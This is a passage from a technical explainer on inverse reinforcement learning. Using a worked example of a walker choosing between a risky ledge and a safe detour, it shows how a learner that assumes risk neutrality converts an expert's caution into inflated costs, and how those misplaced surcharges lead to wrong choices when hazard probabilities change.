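# How risk-neutral inverse reinforcement learning misreads caution as cost

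## What reward learning assumes about an expert's attitude to risk

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. An algorithm, the learner, takes records of an expert, the person or machine carrying out a task, and searches for costs that would make the expert's behavior sensible. Engineers have used the method to teach a helicopter a skilled pilot's maneuvers and to predict taxi routes, and scientists have used it to study animals. Almost every version assumes that the expert tries to keep average costs low and does not mind how widely outcomes vary around that average. Many people do mind, and a learner that assumes they don't has to attribute their caution to something else.

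### Costs, probabilities and a ledge

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices under uncertainty. It has sets of states and actions, and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Each state-action pair has a cost c(s,a). Much of the literature uses rewards to maximize instead. A cost is a reward with its sign changed, and is more convenient for discussing accidents. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 makes later costs count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

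Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that joins the machine-learning work to an older tradition in econometrics, set out the equation that picks the best policy. Written for costs, it reads

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = the lowest Q(s,a) over all actions a.

Q(s,a) is the cost of acting now plus the average cost of what follows if later choices are good, and the best action is the one with the lowest Q. The sum over s′ computes that average, which already assumes a neutral attitude to risk.

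Most of what follows can be shown with a small example, in which a walker wants to reach the far side of a hill. The path along a ledge has an effort cost of 2 and a 2% chance of a fall, which adds a cost of 100. A detour through the valley has a certain cost of 10. The Q value of the ledge, here its expected cost, is 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4, against 10 for the detour, so a walker who minimizes expected cost takes the ledge.

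### Optimal experts and noisy experts

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Given the states, actions and transition probabilities, the task is to find costs under which no action in any state has a lower Q than the expert's. Usually a great many sets of costs meet this condition. Even costs of zero everywhere meet it, since they make all actions equally good.

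Real people also slip, hesitate and change their minds, and a single slip would contradict a model of a perfect expert. So a second family of models lets the expert be noisily rational:

π(a|s) is proportional to exp(−Q(s,a)/σ).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert picks action a, and σ sets the amount of noise. An action's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze three standard models of the expert: the optimal one, the "Boltzmann-rational" one, and one that maximizes causal entropy. The last two use the formula above but define Q differently. In the Boltzmann-rational model, Q assumes that the expert chooses optimally from the next step on. The entropy model adds a bonus for randomness to the expert's objective, so its Q accounts for future noise. It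 belongs to the line of work that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) began in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rawat and Rust show that economists had derived the same choice probabilities in a different way. In the economists' models, the person responds to things the observer cannot see rather than choosing at random.

Noise lets these models explain an occasional detour, but not a preference for detours. With σ = 2, a noisy walker who compares average costs takes the detour about 5% of the time. More noise pushes that share towards one half but never past it. If a walker takes the detour on most days, no value of σ can reconcile that with costs of 2, 100 and 10, so some other part of the model must change.

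### What a reward is for

Behavior cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action from each recorded state, is simpler than inferring costs and needs no theory of what the expert wants. The argument for learning a reward instead is transfer, the use of a reward learned in one environment to choose actions in another. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In their example of highway driving, replaying an expert's path would be useless because the traffic is different each time.

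Following Russell, Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment, such as in the noise levels of the transitions, will probably make a copied policy unusable but does not affect whether the reward transfers. Economists rely on the same idea when they predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners that was fitted under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used to compute what people would do under quite different rates. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 360 million parameters to learn route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

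The promise holds only if the learned reward correctly captures why the expert acted. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not require this. They prove that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, and they say that it may never recover that reward. But their proof covers only the transition probabilities under which the expert gave the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate argue that a learner built for imitation can infer the wrong preferences as long as they help it imitate, but that a learner built to find out what a person wants must infer the right ones. Transfer to a hill with a different chance of falling seems to require the right preferences too.

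### The assumption of risk neutrality

Write Z for the total cost that an expert will run up, which is uncertain beforehand. A risk-neutral expert ranks plans by

ρ(Z) = E[Z],

the expected value of Z, and so treats a 2% chance of losing 100 exactly like a certain loss of 2. All three of the standard expert models do this. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, find the assumption in models from Ng and Russell's onwards, and point out a consequence: the expert's attitude to risk can show up only indirectly, through the reward. Where nothing is uncertain this does no harm. They prove that in a deterministic environment their own risk-sensitive expert behaves just like a risk-neutral one, so the assumption starts to matter only when chance comes in.

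Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, look for a way to assess risk that falls between planning for the average outcome and planning for the worst case. A passenger might not be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average, but a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive. The candidates are called risk measures. A risk measure is a rule ρ that turns an uncertain cost into one number, and the expected value is one example.

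In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) say they were the first to build such rules into inverse reinforcement learning in a general form, though neuroeconomists had earlier fitted narrower models of risk to people's choices. Their method estimates the expert's risk measure, and if necessary the costs as well, from demonstrations. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended the approach to experts who plan over several rounds of uncertainty. Both groups took their risk measures from finance and operations research and tested the approach on ten people in a simulated driving game.

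### Putting a number on an uncertain cost

The best known of these is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a level α between 0 and 1,

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ,

where VaR_τ(Z), the value at risk, is the smallest cost that Z exceeds with probability at most τ. In plain terms, CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and smaller values of α mean more caution.

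At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes on the ledge consists of every fall (2 in 100 crossings, at a total cost of 102 each) and enough safe crossings to make up the rest (8 in 100, at a cost of 2 each). The average cost over that tenth is (0.02 × 102 + 0.08 × 2)/0.1 = 22. The detour always costs 10, so a walker who minimizes CVaR at this level takes the detour. This cautious walker is the expert in the rest of the example. The walker would make the same choice at any α below 0.25, where the two paths tie.

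Singh and colleagues define CVaR as the average of Z given that Z is at or above its (1 − α)-quantile, but only for continuous costs. Using that formula to check the ledge example by computer gives the wrong answer, because the ledge has only two outcomes. At α = 0.1 the quantile is 2, and both outcomes are at or above 2, so the formula returns the plain average of 4, which is the risk-neutral value.

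An older rule is the entropic risk, which Howard and Matheson used in 1972 in what *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) counts as the first treatment of risk in Markov decision processes:

(1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)].

It takes the exponential of the costs before averaging, which gives large costs more weight, and then converts the result back into units of cost. As θ shrinks to zero, it approaches the ordinary average. At θ = 0.02 the ledge has a risk-adjusted cost of 8.0 and the walker still takes it, but at θ = 0.03 that cost rises to 12.8 and the walker goes round.

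Entropic risk is awkward to use because the effect of a given θ depends on the units of cost. If θ stays at 0.02 but every cost on the hill doubles, as it would if counted in a coin of half the value, the ledge comes to 40.4 against 20 for the detour, and the same walker switches to the detour. Singh and colleagues raise a related complaint from economics, that a very slight aversion to moderate losses implies an unrealistically strong aversion to large ones under a rule of this type.

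Coherent risk measures avoid the problem with units. A measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions, which Artzner and colleagues proposed for finance in 1999:

- Monotonicity: if Z never costs more than Z′, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost a adds exactly a to the risk, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ.
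- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so that taking two risks together is never worse than taking them apart.

The expected value and CVaR meet all four conditions. Entropic risk fails the last two. The sum of the mean and the variance, a popular choice in robotics, fails the first, and Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the consequence with two controllers. One costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chances, and the other costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller is never worse, but it scores 3.75 against 3.44 for the second because its costs are more spread out, so a robot that minimizes the score picks the second.

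Coherent measures matter here mainly because of a representation theorem. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, a risk measure is coherent if and only if

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

for some closed, convex set P of probability distributions. This set is the risk envelope. Every coherent risk measure is thus an ordinary average, computed under the most pessimistic distribution that the envelope contains. An envelope that holds only the true distribution gives risk neutrality, and one that holds every possible distribution gives the worst case.

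For CVaR, the envelope consists of all distributions in which each outcome's probability is at most 1/α times its original value. On the ledge with α = 0.1, the chance of a fall can therefore rise to 20%, which again gives an expected cost of 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22. The cautious walker, who knows that the chance is 2%, chooses between these paths as a risk-neutral walker would who believed it was 20%, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart from this one choice. This account represents caution as a change in the probabilities, not in the costs.

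Singh and colleagues use the Ellsberg paradox to show that the difference is real. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose to draw from the first urn when offered $10 for a red ball, and also when offered $10 for a black one. No assignment of values to the two outcomes can explain both choices, because the distortion is in the probabilities. Their envelope also covers this aversion to unknown probabilities, since one can read it as the set of distributions the expert is unsure about.

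### Caution over several steps

A walk has many steps, and a risk measure can apply to the whole of it or to each step in turn. A nested risk measure goes step by step. With Z₀, Z₁, Z₂ and so on for the costs at successive times, and ρ₀, ρ₁ and so on for one-step risk measures,

ρ(Z₀, Z₁, Z₂, …) = Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + …)).

At each step, the expert treats the risk of all later steps as a cost and applies the one-step rule to it again.

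This construction keeps risk assessments consistent over time. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) states the principle roughly as follows. If two plans are identical until some later time, and the first will look at least as good as the second then, the first should not look riskier now. A nested measure always satisfies this principle, but CVaR of the total cost can violate it. Majumdar and Pavone give an example, with α = 2/3, in which a plan looks unacceptable at the start even though it will look acceptable one step later whatever happens.

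The number that nested CVaR produces is hard to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone admit. Suppose the walker faces ten such ledges in a row and walks on after any fall. CVaR at α = 0.1 for the whole journey is about 137. The nested version, with the same α at every ledge, gives 22 each time and 220 in all. The same α therefore means quite different amounts of caution in the two models, and it would be a mistake to use a value fitted in one model in the other.

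The choice also affects what a cautious expert's behavior looks like. Lazzati and Metelli imagine someone who can take €50 for certain or gamble on €150 or nothing. The person may well gamble if they already have €1,000 but may prefer the €50 if they have nothing, even though the decision is otherwise the same. An expert who cares about the spread of possible totals therefore has reason to consider what has already happened. A risk-neutral expert never needs to, so the standard models let the expert's choice depend only on the present state.

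A risk-neutral learner observing the cautious walker on the hill must weight a fall by its 2% probability, so it explains the detour by raising the cost of the fall, or of stepping onto the ledge, until the detour has the lower average cost. The raised cost reproduces the walker's choice on this hill, but it can lead the learner to pick the wrong path on another hill where the chance of a fall is different.

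## Working out the extra cost a risk-neutral learner infers

Suppose a learner sees the cautious walker take the detour. It knows every number on the hill except F, the cost of a fall, and assumes that the walker minimizes expected cost. The choice of the detour, at 10, over the ledge, with its effort of 2 and its 2% chance of a fall, then gives the learner one inequality,

2 + 0.02F ≥ 10,

so it concludes that F is at least 400, four times the true figure. It can't conclude anything more. A fall cost of 400 and one of 40,000 explain the detour equally well, and the learner needs some extra rule to pick one. The linear program in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives, so it tends to push F up towards whatever limit its user sets.

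A learner can infer more from a walker who sometimes errs. If the walker in the noisily rational model instead scores each path by CVaR at α = 0.1, the ledge scores 22. With σ = 2, the probability of taking the ledge is 1/(1 + exp((22 − 10)/2)), or about 0.25%. A learner that knows σ, perhaps from watching the walker choose between two safe paths, can invert this formula to recover the 22. It needs many crossings to do so, because even 4,000 include only about ten on the ledge and leave the estimate with a standard error of roughly 0.6.

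The learner now has an equation in place of an inequality. With x for the cost of stepping onto the ledge,

x + 0.02F = 22.

If the learner keeps the step at its true cost of 2, it must infer that a fall costs 1,000, which adds 900 to the cost of the outcome. If it keeps the fall at its true cost of 100, it must infer that the step costs 20, which adds 18 to the cost of the approach. It can also raise both costs by smaller amounts.

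| | Cost of the ledge step | Cost of a fall | Expected cost of the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Surcharge on the outcome | 2 | 1,000 | 22 |
| Surcharge on the approach | 20 | 100 | 22 |
| Half of each | 11 | 550 | 22 |

The last three rows predict exactly the same choices on this hill, including how often mistakes occur, so observing more crossings of it cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ only on hills where the chance of falling is different.

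### A formula for any nested risk measure

An expert with a nested risk measure solves almost the same equation as a risk-neutral one, with ρ in place of the average:

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + βρ(V(s′)), with V(s) = the lowest Q(s,a) over all actions a.

V measures later costs as the cautious expert sees them, and V(s′) is an uncertain cost because the next state s′ is uncertain. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) credits Ruszczyński (2010) with showing that this recursion gives the nested risk. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, prove that such an expert has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, under some conditions on continuity and the size of the costs. This result matters because a risk-neutral learner with costs on states and actions can properly explain only policies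 of that kind.

Someone who knows the true costs and the expert's risk measure can work out a cost function that a risk-neutral learner could infer:

1. Solve the expert's equation for V. In a task with an end, work backwards from the last step. In an endless one, repeat the update until V settles.
2. For each state and action, compute the plain average E[V(s′)] and the risk-adjusted value ρ(V(s′)), with the same transition probabilities in both.
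3. Multiply the difference by β and add it to the true cost.

In symbols, the learned cost is

ĉ(s,a) = c(s,a) + β(ρ(V(s′)) − E[V(s′)]).

Without discounting, β is 1 and the surcharge is ρ(V(s′)) − E[V(s′)]. On the ledge, the next state is either a fall, with V = 100, or the far side, with V = 0. The average of V is 2 and its CVaR is 20, so the surcharge is 18. The learned cost of the step is 20, as in the table.

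The proof that this cost fits is a single substitution. Put ĉ into the risk-neutral equation, and try the cautious expert's V as the solution:

ĉ(s,a) + βE[V(s′)] = c(s,a) + βρ(V(s′)) = Q(s,a).

The averages cancel, and taking the lowest value over all actions gives V(s) again, so V also solves the learner's equation. It is the only solution when β is below 1, by a standard theorem that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) set out in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*. In a task that ends, the backward calculation gives the same V without discounting.

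The substitution shows that every action has the same Q in both models. The best action and the gaps between actions therefore match, and so do a noisy expert's choice probabilities for every σ. The same holds for the entropy model, which uses a smoothed minimum in place of the lowest Q. Singh and colleagues fitted a cautious version of this model to their drivers. In all these cases the fit is perfect, so more data from the training environment can't expose the mistake.

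This ĉ is still only one of many costs that fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove for the entropy model that one can choose any value function v at all, and exactly one reward will then reproduce the observed policy and have v as its value function. Written for costs, it is

ĉ(s,a) = v(s) − βE[v(s′)] − σ log π(a|s).

Setting v to the cautious expert's own V turns this into the surcharge formula. A v that assigns 1,000 to the fallen state leaves the ledge step at 2 and puts the surcharge on the outcome. An environment with n states and k actions has nk unknown costs, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same count.

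The surcharge formula is correct for a learner whose values for later states agree with the expert's. This condition nearly holds when an engineer sets the cost of a crash from repair bills and has the learner infer only the costs of the maneuvers that precede it.

### Where the surcharge gathers

If the risk envelope contains the true distribution, as it always does for CVaR, the highest expected cost over the envelope is at least the true expected cost. The extra cost the learner infers is then zero or positive everywhere.

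It is zero wherever the next state is certain, however dreadful that state may be. A walker who approaches the ledge along a safe track pays no surcharge on the track. With two possible next states, the surcharge is

β × (the rise in the probability of the worse state) × (the gap in V between the two states),

so it's large only where a small change of luck makes a big difference to later costs. For CVaR it can never exceed β(1 − α) times the gap between the best and the worst next state. For entropic risk, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an approximation that amounts to a surcharge of θ/2 times the variance of V(s′), again before discounting. The approximation is poor for rare disasters. On the ledge with θ = 0.02 it gives a surcharge of 2.0, and the exact figure is 4.0.

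A slightly larger example shows the pattern. A path runs beside a drop and has three lanes. At each step there is a 2% chance that a gust pushes the walker one lane nearer the edge, and going over costs 100 and ends the walk. Nothing else costs anything. A walker who applies CVaR at α = 0.1 at every step treats each gust as if it had a 20% chance, so the surcharge is 0.18 times the gap in V between being pushed and not being pushed. It comes to the following:

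| Lane | One step left | Two steps left | Three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the edge | 18.0 | 14.4 | 11.5 |
| Middle | 0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Farthest from the edge | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The true cost of walking in any of these lanes is zero, but anyone reading the learned costs would think the walker simply dislikes being near drops, and dislikes it more the nearer they are. The numbers in the top row fall as the walk gets longer because a walker beside the edge with several steps to go already expects trouble, so one gust changes the outlook less.

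### The same caution as a change in probabilities

Write q for the most pessimistic distribution in the risk envelope. For a coherent risk measure, the surcharge is then

β Σ (q(s′) − p(s′)) V(s′).

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes the nested case as an expected value in a process where an adversary shifts the transition probabilities at each step but must stay within the envelope. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) make a similar assumption about people in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

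Under q, a fall on the ledge has a 20% chance, so it adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the cost the cautious walker expects. The learner fixes the probability at 2%, so it can only reach 20 by raising the cost of a fall to 1,000. Behavior on this hill depends on the product of the two numbers, so a learner that fixes one at the wrong value must also get the other wrong.

The distorted probabilities are not quite a belief, however, because the pessimistic q depends on V. If someone put a net under the drop and a wasps' nest on the far side of the path, the extra weight would move to being blown towards the wasps. A walker who wrongly believed that gusts blow towards the drop 20% of the time would still believe it after these changes.

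Entropic risk can be read similarly, with an added penalty. In the representation that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give, the adversary can choose any distribution, but the penalty is larger for distributions further from the true one. At θ = 0.02, the walker acts as if the chance of a fall were 13.1%, which would make the expected cost of a fall 13.1. Subtracting the penalty of 7.1 leaves 6.0, and adding the effort of 2 gives the ledge's risk-adjusted cost of 8.0.

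Singh and colleagues estimated such distortions from people in their driving game, who followed an erratic car that braked with probability 0.3 in each 1.5-second interval. For one very cautious driver, the fitted envelope gave braking a probability of roughly 0.5 to 0.85. That range excludes the true value, so the argument that surcharges are never negative doesn't apply. The formula gives a surcharge where braking is the high-cost outcome, as it is for a driver close behind. But the envelope also gave a very low probability to the lead car accelerating, so the formula can give a discount in situations where being left behind has the highest cost. The experimenters never told the participants the probabilities, so this driver may have been partly mistaken about how often the lead car braked. A risk-neutral learner would turn such a mistake into costs just as it does caution.

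### How the available features decide the placement

So far the learner could set a separate cost for each state and action. Most learners are more constrained, because an engineer decides in advance what the cost may depend on. Where the learner assigns the extra cost depends on this choice at least as much as on the expert.

If costs may depend on the state and the action, the learner can add the surcharge to the approach, as in the formula. If they may also depend on the next state, it can add the surcharge to the accident instead. One way is to multiply the later cost of each next state by q(s′)/p(s′), the factor by which the expert's pessimism inflates that state's probability. For a fall, the factor is 0.2/0.02 = 10, which raises the cost from 100 to 1,000. Cao and colleagues note that letting costs depend on the next state adds no generality in a fixed environment, since only the average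 cost over next states affects what the expert does.

State-only costs are more restrictive. If the ledge has its own square on the map, the learner can add the surcharge there. But suppose the walker picks a path from a single starting point, and the learner knows the effort of each path and can add costs only to states. An extra cost on the starting point can't make the ledge less attractive than the detour, because it applies to both paths. Skalse and Abate show that, for a fixed policy, each value function corresponds to exactly one state-only reward. A learner that kept the cautious walker's values would therefore have to add nothing to the starting point, since the walker takes the detour and the detour's true cost is 10. It would then calculate a cost of 4 for the ledge and predict the wrong path. To explain the detour, it has to raise the cost of a fall from its true value to at least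 400.

With more options, the learner may be unable to find a fall cost that fits. A second ledge on the hill might take the same effort of 2 but carry a 15% chance of a fall. For a walker who minimizes CVaR at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes on this path consists entirely of falls, so its risk-adjusted cost is 102. A risk-neutral learner needs a fall cost of 667 to reproduce that number and 1,000 to reproduce the 22 for the first ledge. If both falls lead to the same state, no single cost can reproduce both numbers. A learner with state-only costs usually has this problem when it observes a noisy expert choosing among three or more actions, because with n states and k actions, the n unknown costs have to satisfy n(k − 1) equations. The learner then settles for costs that fit imperfectly.

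Many practical systems have only a handful of hand-picked features, and there the surcharge can disappear from view. Singh and colleagues fitted their drivers' costs with six features, once with a coherent risk measure and once with a risk-neutral model. The weights sum to one, so they show relative importance only. For four of the features, the two fits gave these weights:

| Feature | Very cautious driver, risk-sensitive fit | Very cautious driver, risk-neutral fit | Second driver, risk-sensitive fit | Second driver, risk-neutral fit |
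|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being closer than 2.5 m | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Being farther back than 2.5 m | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

The second driver, who seemed unsure how often the leader would accelerate and often braked early, fits this account, because the risk-neutral model more than doubled the weight on getting too close and cut the weight on hanging back by almost two thirds. The very cautious driver doesn't fit, because the risk-neutral model halved the weight on getting too close and left the rest almost unchanged. That driver stayed about six car lengths behind on average, so the feature for being closer than 2.5 m rarely applied, which may be why its weight is so uninformative.

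In both cases the risk-neutral model also predicted worse. The risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicted following distance by about 22% for the very cautious driver and about 13% for the other. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting costs can't replace a risk measure. Two drivers are a small sample, and the formula shows that the conclusion can't be true of every learner, since one with a free cost for each state and action would have fitted a nested expert perfectly. The conclusion seems right for a learner with a few fixed features. The expert's caution may show up only as bad predictions in such a model, so someone inspecting it for signs of caution may not find a high weight on the hazard.

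### Experts whose caution no such cost can explain

The formula relies on the expert assessing risk one step at a time. An expert who assesses risk over all the steps together may choose differently in the same state, depending on what has already happened.

Adding an unavoidable ledge to the start of the hill journey shows this. The walker must cross it before making the usual choice between a ledge and a detour, and a fall on the first ledge doesn't end the journey. The walker minimizes the CVaR of the whole journey's cost at α = 0.1. The best plan is to take the detour after a safe first crossing and the second ledge after a fall. This plan has a CVaR of 30.8, compared with 32 for always taking the detour and 44 for always taking the ledge. Any journey with a fall already belongs to the worst tenth, and CVaR is the average cost within that tenth. After a fall, the walker therefore only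 has to minimize average cost, and the ledge has a lower average cost than the detour.

A risk-neutral learner with costs on states and actions would have to make the ledge cost both less and more than the detour in the same state. Its only option is to make the two costs equal. Like the constant reward that *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls trivial, equal costs fit any choice between the two paths, so they can't predict which one the walker will take. A learner that allows for noise might not detect this conflict. With σ = 2, it would infer from the walker taking the second ledge on 2% of journeys that the ledge costs 17.8 and that the walker occasionally takes it by mistake.

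Lazzati and Metelli make the same point with their choice between a certain €50 and a gamble on €150 or nothing. In the full version (Example 3.1), an earlier action decides whether the person reaches that choice with nothing or with €1,000, but the state is the same either way. The example leaves the odds open, but suppose they are even and the person values a total of x euros at √x. With nothing in hand, the safe option is worth 7.07 and the gamble 6.12. With €1,000 in hand, the safe option is worth 32.40 and the gamble 32.77, so the person now prefers the gamble. No single reward for taking the gamble in that state can produce both choices.

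Their Proposition 3.1 quantifies what an expert would lose by ignoring the past. In the environment they use to prove it, a coin toss first gives the expert a reward of 1 or 0. The expert then takes either 0.5 for certain or a 65% chance of 1. The expert's utility is 0 for a total reward of 0, then 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.99 for totals of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The expert therefore gains a lot from getting any reward at all and quite a lot from reaching 2, but little from the steps in between. The best plan is to gamble after winning the toss and play safe after losing it, which gives an expected utility of 3.0. Any rule that ignores the toss, including picking at random, gives 2.6.

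The proposition gives the loss as 0.5, but these numbers give 0.4. The equation meant to set the odds in the proof has no real solution, and the rounded value that Lazzati and Metelli print does not produce the stated loss. The proposition is still true. Utilities in their model range from 0 to the number of steps, here four, and an extra idle step widens that range enough to choose utilities that give exactly 0.5.

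This expert chooses the gamble half the time, so the learner infers that the gamble and the safe option are equally good. A machine that follows the learned reward will get 2.6 whichever option it chooses.

People do seem to behave this way. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step task with money rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on their winnings so far. But the questions listed the winnings, which could have encouraged participants to consider them, and nobody had to act on their answers.

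The surcharge formula still applies to some experts who care about the whole total. With entropic risk and no discounting, costs already incurred multiply every option's score by the same factor, so they don't affect the comparison. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that, without discounting, the step-by-step and whole-total problems are equivalent for all the risk measures they consider. This is true of entropic risk but not of CVaR, which is among them. With CVaR, the two approaches gave 220 and 137 for ten ledges in a row.

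Discounting breaks the equivalence for entropic risk as well. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take an example from Jaquette in which someone chooses between the same two gambles at every second step, and each step halves the value of later payoffs. One gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal chances. The other pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, so it is safer but has a lower average. A person who applies entropic risk step by step, with a risk parameter of 1, always picks the safer gamble. A person who applies it to the discounted total picks the safer gamble the first time and the riskier one every time after that, because the later stakes are too small to justify much caution. The state is the same at each choice, so a cost that depends only on state and action can't reproduce the switch.

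The standard remedy in planning is to enlarge the state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz add the total reward so far and the current discount, and the best policy then depends only on the enlarged state. Lazzati and Metelli explain that this doesn't work for an ordinary learner, because it hasn't yet inferred the rewards and so can't compute the total. It would have to record the entire history of states and actions instead. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about 100 million possible histories after five steps. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to keep the original states and learn a utility function for the total reward.

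## Predicting the errors when hazard probabilities change

Experts often demonstrate in places where accidents are rarer or more common than where the learned reward will be used. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will run on city streets. If the drivers were cautious, the reward learned from them contains an extra penalty that fits the track's accident probabilities. The penalty's effect on city streets depends on where in the reward function the learner put it.

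### The ledge at four fall probabilities

Suppose that only the chance of a fall from the ledge changes. The cautious walker, who applies CVaR at α = 0.1, knows the new chance. So do two risk-neutral learners that watched the walker when the chance was 2% and correctly inferred that the ledge was worth 22 to the walker. One put the surcharge on the outcome, so it charges 1,000 for a fall. The other put it on the approach, so it charges 20 for stepping onto the ledge. For a fall probability p, they value the ledge as follows:

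- the expert at 2 + 100 × min(p/0.1, 1)
- the learner with the surcharge on the outcome at 2 + 1,000p
- the learner with the surcharge on the approach at 20 + 100p

| Chance of a fall | True average cost | Expert | Surcharge on the outcome | Surcharge on the approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 82 | 82 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 102 | 302 | 50 |

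A learner picks the wrong path only when the cost of the alternative lies between the cost it assigns to the ledge and the cost the expert assigns. If a guardrail makes falls impossible, the expert takes the ledge at a cost of 2. The learner with the surcharge on the approach still assigns the ledge a cost of 20, so it keeps taking the detour at a cost of 10, which is 8 more than necessary on every trip.

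At a fall probability of 0.08, the same learner makes the opposite mistake. If the alternative costs 50, the walker takes it, because someone this cautious treats crossing the ledge as equivalent to a cost of 82. The learner puts that cost at 28, so it crosses. Crossing does have the lower average cost, at only 10, but it is reckless by the walker's standards, which the demonstrations were meant to convey.

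The learner with the surcharge on the outcome gets both of these choices right but gets the choice wrong when the hazard probability is 0.3. If the alternative costs 150, the walker takes the ledge, which can cost at most 102. The learner assigns the ledge a cost of 302, so it takes the longer route.

Splitting the surcharge between the step and the fall doesn't avoid these mistakes. A learner that assigns a cost of 11 to the step and 550 to a fall calculates expected costs for the ledge of 11, 22, 55 and 176 in the four cases. It makes the right choice when the probability of a fall is 0.08, but it takes an unnecessary detour at 0 and is too cautious at 0.3.

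The guardrail problem gets worse on a longer path because the learner adds a surcharge at every step. In the example of the three lanes beside a drop, a cautious walker with three steps left values the lane next to the edge at 48.8 when each gust has a 2% chance of occurring. On a day with no wind, all three lanes have zero cost. A learner that uses the surcharges calculated for that path adds 11.5, 14.4 and 18.0 for the three steps, so it still values the edge lane at 43.9, only a tenth below 48.8.

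### Why the surcharge on the outcome works below α

In the table, the learner with the surcharge on the outcome agrees exactly with the expert until the chance of a fall passes α. A formula for CVaR that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use shows why. It also works for costs with only a few possible values, like those on the ledge:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of {w + (1/α) E[max(Z − w, 0)]}.

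Here w is a threshold, and the formula multiplies the average excess over it by 1/α. On the ledge, the best threshold is 2 when the chance of a fall is below 10%. Putting w = 2 into the formula gives 2 + 1,000p, which is the learner's value at every p. In effect, the learner computes CVaR with the threshold that was right during training and never changes it. When the chance of a fall is above 10%, the best threshold is 102, so the expert's value stays at 102 while the learner's keeps rising with p.

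The risk envelope leads to the same conclusion. The pessimistic distribution multiplies the chance of a fall by the full factor of 10 as long as the result is at most 1, so a constant tenfold increase in the fall cost reproduces the expert's caution. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives an example at the limit, where a bad transition with a 10% chance becomes certain. When the chance of a fall, p, is above 10%, the factor is only 1/p, and the fall cost that would match the expert is 100/p. At 30% this is 333, a third of the cost the learner assigns.

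This exact agreement requires the learner to have inferred the full value of 22, which it can do by watching a walker who sometimes errs. If it instead watched a walker who never errs and settled on the minimum fall cost of 400, it assigns a value of 6 to a ledge with a 1% chance of a fall and crosses it, whereas the expert assigns that ledge 12 and takes the detour.

### Entropic risk gives no safe range

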